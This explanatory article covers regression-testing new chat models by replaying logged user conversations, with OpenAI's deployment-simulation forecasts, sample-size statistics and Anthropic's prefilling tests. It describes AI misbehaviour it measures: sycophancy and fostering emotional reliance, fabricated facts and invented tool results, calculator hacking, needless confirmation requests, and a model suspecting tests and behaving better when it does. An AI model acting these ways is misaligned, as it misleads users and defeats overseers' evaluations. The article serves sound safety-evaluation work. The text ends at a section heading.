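# Using real user conversations as regression tests for model safety updates

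## Conversation logs, model updates and regression tests

Before a company replaces the model behind a chat service, it can try the new model on conversations that people had with the old one. It looks for safety regressions, which are safety-relevant behaviours that are worse in the new model than in the old one, such as giving dangerous advice to someone in distress. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version Deployment Simulation and described it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after every change. Here, the test material is what people typed to a chatbot, sometimes about their health, work or marriages.

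### What a company stores and what it changes

A conversation log is the stored record of what users and a deployed model wrote to each other. Companies often keep other data with it, such as the user's account and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down the user gave a reply. The user's data settings partly determine what a company may do with a log.

Deployed models change often. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates are made. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring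 ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and to users' liking, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

A company can also change a chatbot without retraining it. It can rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives with each conversation, or adjust the filters, which are separate programs that screen messages and replies and block some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the model for safety and what it found, describes system prompts as easy to modify but weaker in their effect than training. Changing a system prompt can still make a product worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool to make replies less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the line made the tool worse at coding,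 and the company removed it four days later.

Side effects of this kind are common because every update changes the same model, and nothing limits its effects to the behaviour the designers meant to change. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. The researchers did not intend to reduce reliability. Their instructions for making replies warmer were to add empathy and reassurance while keeping every factual detail intact. Safety training can have similar side effects. When OpenAI compared the standard GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations resembling real use, the new model handled requests for illicit advice better but did worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the replies on sexual exploitation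 and judged the violations to be of low severity.

### Regression testing in software

Programmers faced the same problem long before chatbots. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, gives a simple example of a test: ask a calculator program to subtract 5 from 2, and check that the result is −3. The test has a known input and a known correct output, and a machine can repeat it thousands of times a day. Bender explains that repetition matters because, in a complex system, repairing one fault often causes another where engineers have adapted their own code to the first. At one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of the program that serves Google's search pages contained faults that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's technical lead then required tests with every change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half.

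A regression test is a test that programmers rerun after a change to make sure that what used to work still works. Many of these tests are created when someone finds an input that makes the program fail, fixes the program, and keeps the input as a test. *Testing and feedback loops*, an essay from an engineer's blog, Made of Bugs, compares the practice to a ratchet, because the collection of awkward cases only grows and the program gradually handles more of them correctly. For this to work, the desired behaviour has to stay roughly constant, the tests have to run on every change, and every fix has to add a test. The program must also be "smooth", meaning that passing one case gives some confidence about similar cases. The essay also recommends copying records of real use, such as web requests, almost directly into the test collection, with tools to redact sensitive data. Chat companies now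 do very nearly the same with conversations.

### Why language models make it harder

Unlike a calculator, a language model can answer the same message well once and badly the next time, because it usually picks each next word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, but *You've Changed* (2025) points out that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs. The paper cites measurements in which 60 to 70% of coding tasks gave no identical test outputs across repeated requests. Software engineers try to get rid of "flaky" tests, which pass and fail at random, but some flakiness is unavoidable when testing language models.

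Individual answers vary by chance, but some also change permanently when the model is updated. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or harmless and treated each pair of versions as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even among the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% made at least one right answer wrong. For 63.8% of the answers that became wrong, the model had given the same label in all 20 repeated runs, so most were not borderline cases.

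The models in that experiment are old, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found such flips in several more recent families of openly available models, on quiz questions, mathematics and code. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu set every model to always pick its most likely next word, so random variation in wording does not explain the difference.

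If one failed test meant a fault, as it does in a calculator, nearly every update to a language model would fail. An overall average is too coarse, because it can hide damage concentrated in one group of cases. In one of Ma and colleagues' two datasets, which consists of GitHub discussions, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the material but 90% of the newly wrong answers. Ma and colleagues therefore propose testing groups of similar cases and raising an alarm only when a group's score drops by more than a set amount. *CASPER* (2026) automates this proposal. The choice of groups matters a good deal for safety, because a dangerous failure may occur in only one kind of conversation.

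There is also rarely one right answer to compare with. Many different replies to a person who has just lost a job could be fine, but a test can still check that a reply stays within certain limits. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model or its prompt changes. The tests don't require identical wording, but check for new factual errors, weakened refusals or leaks of sensitive data.

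At this scale, another language model, called a grader, usually labels each reply as acceptable or not, following fixed instructions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's method, used a version of GPT-5 for its graders. Each grader checked for one kind of misbehaviour and labelled only the last reply in the conversation.

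Graders make mistakes, and it can be hard to tell how many. When OpenAI compared its factual-error grader with human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader had tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers had. A grader that errs equally on the old and new models may still rank them correctly. It is worse if the grader misjudges the new model more often because its style is different, since a change in style then appears as a change in safety.

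### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

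OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. In the second, a longer one published on 2 May, it described the training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

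The update had gone through OpenAI's normal review. Its scores on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a live trial that gives a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Only staff who tried the model by hand had misgivings, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that they were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing.

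*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a somewhat clearer warning. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened an internal chat channel about sycophancy before the release. Perhaps both accounts are true, and colleagues discussed the worry without ever making it a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the unease of its experts, and it later said it had been wrong to follow the test results.

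No test blocked the release because none in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to extract something harmful. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The live trial was a poor substitute for such a test because it largely measured what users liked, and users' taste for flattery had helped cause the problem in training.

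OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or an expert's impression. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Later documents reflect some of these changes. The GPT-5 system card has a section on sycophancy, and in October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum that compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with its October replacement.

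Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A regression test compares a new model with its predecessor, so if the predecessor already has the fault, a new model can pass by being no worse.

### Four uses of a log

Stored conversations could have helped in April 2025, but only with a grader for sycophancy. A company can also use them in quite different ways, which people tend to conflate in public discussion of "using chats to improve the model".

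The most familiar use is training, in which conversations or users' reactions to them change the model itself. The GPT-4o update used the thumbs-up signal this way. As part of the remedy, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward signal that scored its replies for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use. Training and testing need separate conversations, because a model trained on the test conversations will look better than it is.

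Monitoring means searching the logs of a model already in service for signs of trouble. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, not yet for psychological distress. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader search at OpenAI, which uses models to check whether the chatbot was at fault in past conversations where the user's mood had worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's behaviour rules. Monitoring can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but only after users have encountered them.

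A live experiment logs how people respond to a model that is still on trial, so it measures real use, which stored conversations can't fully do. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. The score on a fixed set of test conversations fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, so the two methods agreed well in this case. However, a live experiment exposes some users to a model before it is known whether the model is harmful.

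Replay means giving a new model prefixes from old conversations and grading the replies it writes. A prefix is a logged conversation cut off just after a user message, so that a model can write the next reply. The new replies go only to the grader, so a bad one poses no risk to the person whose message prompted it.

Whether a company should test updates this way depends first on whether a model's behaviour on old conversations predicts its behaviour with new users well enough to justify approving or holding back a release. It also depends on whether the company is justified in using the conversations, since people wrote them to get help and not to test a later product. The two questions are hard to separate because weak evidence would justify little intrusion, and every rule that lets people keep their conversations out of the test also changes which faults the test can find.

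## How a new model is tested on old conversations

Developers can choose the conversations for a replay in two ways. They can test the new model on a failure set, a collection of conversations that an earlier model handled badly, to find out whether they have fixed known faults. Or they can use random-sample replay to estimate how often faults will occur once people use the model. For this, they draw conversations at random from recent logs, whether or not anything went wrong in them, and count how many of the new model's replies are unacceptable.

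The two tests are easy to confuse because both use real conversations and produce a percentage, but one percentage can be hundreds of times the other. On OpenAI's failure set, 21% of GPT-5.4's replies in the harassment category broke the company's rules. When Williams and colleagues measured the same model in real use, about 0.063% of replies did. The first figure is so high because OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty.

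### Failure sets

OpenAI calls its failure set Production Benchmarks ("production" means live service) and publishes the scores under the heading "Challenging Prompts". It introduced the set with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for users, when models were already scoring so well on an older, standard set that it no longer showed much progress. The newer conversations cover several languages and run over many turns. A grader checks the new model's replies against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share that comply. OpenAI runs the test without the product's filters, so the score measures the model alone and not what a user would see.

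OpenAI's own wording may have added to the confusion. The GPT-5 system card described these conversations as "representative of production data", although OpenAI had designed the set to be hard. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is clearer, explaining that OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

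Another of OpenAI's failure sets is even more like a software engineer's collection of old bugs. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measured whether the new reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. A model could avoid the flagged error but still make a new one. Failure sets remain in use alongside newer methods. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, lists both the challenging prompts and the user-flagged errors.

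A failure set cannot show which faults are common, because its scores depend on how hard the chosen cases are, and there is no reason for the difficulty to be equal across categories. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the cases on graphic violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content. In real use, however, Williams and colleagues found about 14 violations per 100,000 replies for violence and about 110 for sexual content. The model also had a perfect score on requests for help with non-violent crime, but in real use it broke that rule about 11 times per 100,000 replies.

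One could try to convert the scores into rates. To give the failure set a fair chance as a forecasting tool, Williams and colleagues did this for each category with the formula

log q = α log x + β

where x is the share of bad replies on the failure set and q is the rate in real use. They found the α and β that best fitted three earlier models, then put in GPT-5.4's score and read off a predicted rate. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and in the extremism category none of the three had failed a single case, so that line had almost nothing to go on.

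### Random-sample replay, step by step

The share of bad replies in a random sample is itself the forecast, so no conversion is necessary. In the procedure Williams and colleagues describe, researchers take recent conversations between users and the currently deployed model, then pick eligible user messages uniformly at random. Eligible messages come only from users whose settings allow this use, among other limits. A conversation with forty eligible user messages therefore has forty chances of entering the sample, which is right for estimating a rate per reply. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes sampling conversations uniformly and replacing the last reply in each. This gives long and short conversations equal weight, and the result is a rate for final replies only.

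The researchers keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message. This may include many earlier messages and the old model's replies to them. They give this text to the new model in a setting that resembles the live product, and the new model writes one reply.

Developers stop at one reply from the new model because the user's next message in the log was a response to the old model and may make no sense after a different reply. They could have another model play the user, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Testing only one reply misses any harm that builds up as a user and the new model influence each other.

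Before counting anything, the researchers run an automated audit, which searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that no grader covers yet. If it finds one that matters, they add it to their list and write a grader. The audit gives developers some chance of noticing a gap like the missing sycophancy test of April 2025, but it will still miss behaviour that the auditing model does not recognise as a fault.

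They then freeze the graders, which means that they stop changing each grader's instructions. For GPT-5.4 there were 20 categories. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine mostly concerned misleading conduct, such as inventing search results. For these nine, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For instance, the category "fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true even though its reasoning indicates that they are not. A grader that saw only the reply could hardly distinguish such statements from ordinary errors.

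The estimate for each category is essentially the number of flagged replies divided by the total number of replies. If no replies were flagged, the forecast would be that the fault will never occur. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which makes the estimate (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the total. With no flagged replies in 100,000, the forecast becomes 0.5 per 100,000. When many replies are flagged, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

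If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real replies. For GPT-5.4, they graded about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They checked whether any important kind of misbehaviour was missing from their list, whether each rate had moved in the predicted direction, and how close each predicted rate was to the real one. They measure closeness by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a prediction of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 1.5 if the true rate is 15.

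Few safety tests include this last step. It works only if the measurement stays the same throughout, which is hard when a company keeps improving its tools. By the time OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its replay system too much to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

### The notation

Williams and colleagues write X for the new model and Y for the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. X → Y stands for the set of replies that X writes to prefixes from Y's conversations. The arrow is easy to misread, because it runs from the model that writes the replies back to the source of the prefixes, and so usually from the newer model to the older. For a category of misbehaviour c, they define two rates:

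- r_c(X → Y) is the share of the replayed replies that fall into category c.
- r_c(X) is the share of X's replies that fall into category c when people really use X.

The forecast uses r_c(5.4 → 5.2) as an estimate of r_c(5.4). For harassment, the estimate was 36.5 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 63.4.

A gap like this can come from the replay system or from a change in the conversations. To separate the two causes, the researchers can also measure r_c(5.4 → 5.4) after release, by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from r_c(5.4) comes from the replay system or from chance. A difference between r_c(5.4 → 5.2) and r_c(5.4 → 5.4) comes from a change in the conversations, since the model and the system are the same in both.

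To compare the new model with the old one, OpenAI replays both and compares r_c(5.6 Sol → 5.5) with r_c(5.5 → 5.5). If it took the old model's rate straight from the logs, a flaw in the replay system would affect only the new model's rate. When both models are replayed, a flaw that makes every model look 20% worse than it is doesn't change the ratio between their rates.

### Continuing an older model's bad replies

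Since a prefix usually includes earlier replies, the new model continues a conversation that another model began. In a random sample most of those replies are unremarkable, but Anthropic uses a variant of replay, which it calls prefilling, that deliberately includes bad ones. A newer model picks up partway through real conversations in which users of older Claude models talked about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles. The users had shared these conversations anonymously through a feedback button, and the older models had sometimes responded poorly. The newer model treats the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving.

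On this test, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 only 36%. Anthropic points out that this measures whether a model can recover from the mistakes of a less well-behaved predecessor, not how likely a conversation is to go well from the start. Opus 4.1 did far better when Anthropic gave it single messages that showed a clear risk, with no earlier conversation, responding appropriately 97.2% of the time. Those messages were synthetic, so the missing history may not explain the whole gap, but a model's score on one test doesn't reliably predict its score on the other.

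Recovery is still worth measuring because people may return to a long conversation after the company has replaced the model. The new model then has to continue from whatever the old one wrote.

Anthropic also used prefilling to test for sycophancy, with a broad set of older conversations that it had not filtered for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in a different test, where another Claude model acted out long conversations with each model, all three scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic believes the low rates of correction in the prefilling test reflect a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The selection of conversations may also have lowered the rates,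 since some perhaps contained little to correct.

### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools as well as writing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs, change a database and send requests over a network, sometimes making hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Its next step depends on what each tool returns, and the conversation log has no results for calls that the old model never made.

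Letting the new model use the real tools would be risky, because an untested model could leak private information or delete someone's work during the test. Rebuilding every system exactly as it was on the day of the original task would be safe, but is often infeasible.

Williams and colleagues therefore have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes what the tool would probably have returned. To make its answers realistic, the researchers give it four kinds of help:

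- It sees the original conversation. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary failure of a service. Such failures matter because unexpected errors often lead agents to misbehave.
- It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, where it can really run commands that need no outside connection.
- It can search a database of past tool calls and their results from other conversations, to see what a typical response looks like.
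- It can read from network services, but cannot change anything in them.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original tasks, and GPT-5.5 replayed them. To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator model the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The simulation's win rate is how often the discriminator picked wrongly. Perfect realism would give a win rate of 50%, the rate expected from chance. The win rate was 11.6% without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it. Each kind of help improved realism by itself, and the gains added up.

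A win rate near 50% means that this discriminator could not detect a difference. Both it and the simulator were built on GPT-5.4, and a discriminator built on a stronger model might do better. The researchers tried to make the test demanding by alternately improving the discriminator's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. They also checked more directly by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of those in the real traffic.

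A simulation that is realistic for one model may be less realistic for the next. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's use of Codex in the same way, with a newer model as discriminator, the win rate was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had voiced this suspicion, and still concluded that Astra misbehaved less. The original conversation also becomes less useful to the simulator as models improve, because a new agent may solve the task in a way that the old one never tried.

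### How many replies a test needs

The faults in question are rare, so a sample that sounds enormous may contain only a handful of them. Suppose that a company replays 100,000 prefixes and the grader flags nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance that one reply is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n replies are clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of a 95% confidence bound is the rate at which such a lucky run would occur only 5% of the time:

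(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n

When a test of n replies finds no bad ones, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n. A clean result on 100,000 replies is therefore compatible with 3,000 bad replies in every hundred million, and a large chat service sends a hundred million replies quickly.

Finding a fault that nobody has defined takes more data, because an auditor may overlook a single odd reply. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a fault must appear 20 times on average, which in 700,000 conversations is a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000.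 For a known fault, a clean sample of 100,000 conversations, one-seventh as many, gives about the same limit.

A regression test has to compare two rates, which is even more demanding. Suppose the old model produces bad replies at rate p₁ and the new model at rate p₂, and each model writes n replies to its own random sample of prefixes. The expected difference in the number of bad replies is n(p₂ − p₁). For rare events, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its expected value, so the standard deviation of the difference is about √(n(p₁ + p₂)).

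By the usual 5% standard, a company reports a change only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% "power"), the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard deviations out, or 2.8 in all. Setting n(p₂ − p₁) equal to 2.8 × √(n(p₁ + p₂)) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise from 10 to 20 bad replies per 100,000, the test needs 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 replies from each model. The old model would then produce about 24 bad replies and the new one about 47. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the top of the fraction is ten times smaller and the bottom a hundred times smaller, so the test needs about 2.35 million replies from each model. However rare the fault is, detecting a doubling requires enough replies for the old model to fail about 24 times.

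Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier models. That is slightly too few to reliably detect a doubling in a behaviour's rate from 10 in 100,000 conversations, and far too few to detect a doubling from 1 in 100,000. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

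Grader errors increase the number of replies needed. If the grader wrongly flags 10 good replies per 100,000 from each model, the measured rates become 20 and 30 instead of 10 and 20, and the formula gives 392,000 replies per model instead of 235,000. Half of the old model's flagged replies would then be good, even though a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent in most settings. The formula also assumes that replies are independent. If several prefixes come from one person's long conversation, the replies to them may well go wrong together, and the sample then provides less information than its size suggests.

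Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. A company that tests 20 unchanged categories at the 5% level should expect about one. OpenAI used a looser 10% level for GPT-5.6 Sol, without correcting for the number of categories. This is reasonable if missing a regression is worse than investigating a false one, but it makes a single "significant" result weak evidence of a real change.

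Failure sets, by contrast, need fewer conversations. If the old model fails 20% of the cases and the new one 25%, about 1,100 conversations are enough to detect the difference with the same power. This is a good reason to keep failure sets, even though the result can't be turned into a rate.

### Why the same prefixes form pairs

The calculation above treats the two models' replies as separate samples. If both models answer the same prefixes, each prefix gives a pair of results, and the company can compare the models more precisely. Some conversations are much more likely than others to draw a bad reply from any model, and using the same prefixes ensures that neither model gets more of them by chance.

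Each pair of replies has four possible outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only the new model fails, or only the old model fails. Pairs where both models get the same result don't show which model is worse, so the comparison uses only the pairs where one model failed. Let b be the number of pairs where only the new model failed, and c the number where only the old model failed. If the models are equally safe, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, and the difference b − c has a standard deviation of about √(b + c). McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, is based on this result.

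How much pairing saves depends on how often the models fail on the same prefixes. If they never do, it saves nothing. If every prefix that defeats the old model also defeats the new one, c is zero and only the additional failures count. The same formula, with the two kinds of one-sided failure in place of p₁ and p₂, gives these sample sizes:

| Rise per 100,000 replies | No shared failures | Half of the old model's failures shared | All of the old model's failures shared |
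|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 | 157,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 785,000 | 471,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.35 million | 1.57 million | 785,000 |

The right-hand column is a best case. Models choose their words partly by chance, so even the same model run twice would not fail on exactly the same prefixes. For the same reason, one pair in which only the new model failed does not prove that it is worse on that conversation. Developers would have to run both models on that prefix many times to find out.

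The Codex simulation of GPT-6 Astra had this paired design. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. The difference of 39 is 3.8 standard deviations if no task was flagged for both models, and 4.8 if 20 tasks were. Chance would rarely produce even the smaller figure. For chat conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of replies as separate samples. If both models answered the same prefixes, a paired test could have detected smaller changes with the same number of conversations.

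## What replay has caught, predicted and missed

The fullest evidence on random-sample replay comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often its models would misbehave and then counted how often they did. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They tracked the same 20 categories of misbehaviour throughout, so they could forecast three updates and check each forecast against real use.

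The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because the researchers finalized them before looking at the real rates. They ran the replay for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after both models had been deployed.

### Whether a fault becomes more or less common

Nine categories of disallowed content appear in both the replay and OpenAI's failure set, giving 27 cases to compare across three updates. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the failure set did in 7.

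Williams and colleagues list every case in an appendix, and the list makes the gap look smaller. Three of the failure set's six misses were in the extremism category, where no model had failed any case. The score therefore stayed at zero and each comparison was a tie, which counts as a miss. A developer would see at once that such a test had nothing to measure. Of the other three misses, two concerned help with violent crime and one concerned sexual content.

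| Cases | Replay right | Failure set right |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 only, changes of any size | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Without the extremism category, replay's lead is only two cases, both in one category. Replay got all three extremism changes right, and a failure set that can't register extremism at all has a real weakness. But extremism is so rare that the forecasts rested on very few replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which is two or three flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

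Neither method did much better than chance on the smaller changes. That matters less, since a company can usually tolerate a fault becoming 20% more common. Replay's errors on sexual content are more worrying, because it got the direction wrong in all three updates. It predicted a rise for GPT-5.1, but the rate fell. It then predicted falls for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 with the first and to 110 with the second.

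Across all the tracked categories, including those that the failure set doesn't cover, replay predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

### How close the predicted rates were

Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs (20 categories in three updates). But a forecaster who knew only which faults are generally common would also get a high correlation, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model.

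A harder test is to compare replay with a forecast that nothing will change, which only requires copying the old model's rates. The results did not support the researchers' main hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

They scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the number of bad replies they later counted. They calculated that if neither forecast were better than the other, chance alone would, about 66% of the time, produce an average at least as favourable to replay as the one they observed (p = 0.66). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

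The average conceals some large successes and failures. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
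| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted almost exactly the tripling in invented tool results, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose. These two results nearly cancel out in the researchers' scoring, and most of replay's remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, a fault described below.

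The figures for emotional reliance are troubling given what happened with GPT-4o. This category covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot, demand exclusivity or manipulate the user. Replay predicted that the rate of such replies would fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous level. A company that trusted the forecast would have had no reason to look more closely.

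Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result partly to how little GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay also has some constant errors, which matter most when the true change is small. Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. The explanation is plausible, but a company can't use it to decide which forecasts to trust, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change. The no-change forecast is also bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

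These forecasts are perhaps best used as an alarm. The company would expect the old rates to hold by default and investigate wherever replay results differ greatly from them. For GPT-5.4, this would have drawn attention to the invented tool results before release, but it would not have helped with emotional reliance.

### Forecasts filed, revised and corrected

The researchers preregistered their forecasts by publicly filing the predictions and scoring rules before seeing the results. This prevents people from choosing, consciously or not, the analysis that makes their method look best. The filing's complicated history affects how much the results prove.

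Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay system more realistic, ran it again and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same categories, scoring and statistical tests. The new forecasts were still blind, even though the model was already in use, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

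Once they had seen the results, the researchers found two errors. One was in the program that turned failure-set scores into predicted rates, and correcting it made the failure set's predictions better. The other was a copying mistake. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Both errors had favoured replay. The researchers corrected them and published the results at every stage:

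| Stage | Replay against no change | Replay against failure set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved system | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final p-value for the failure set is just under the usual 5% limit. The researchers say this does not confirm their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The test is also coarse, since nine categories allow only 512 ways to assign the gains and losses, and 24 of those give an average at least as good for replay.

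Only the 6 March forecasts could have helped OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either rival. The improved system may well forecast better, but to show this, OpenAI would have to record forecasts for another model before releasing it, then check them before changing the system again.

### Calculator hacking

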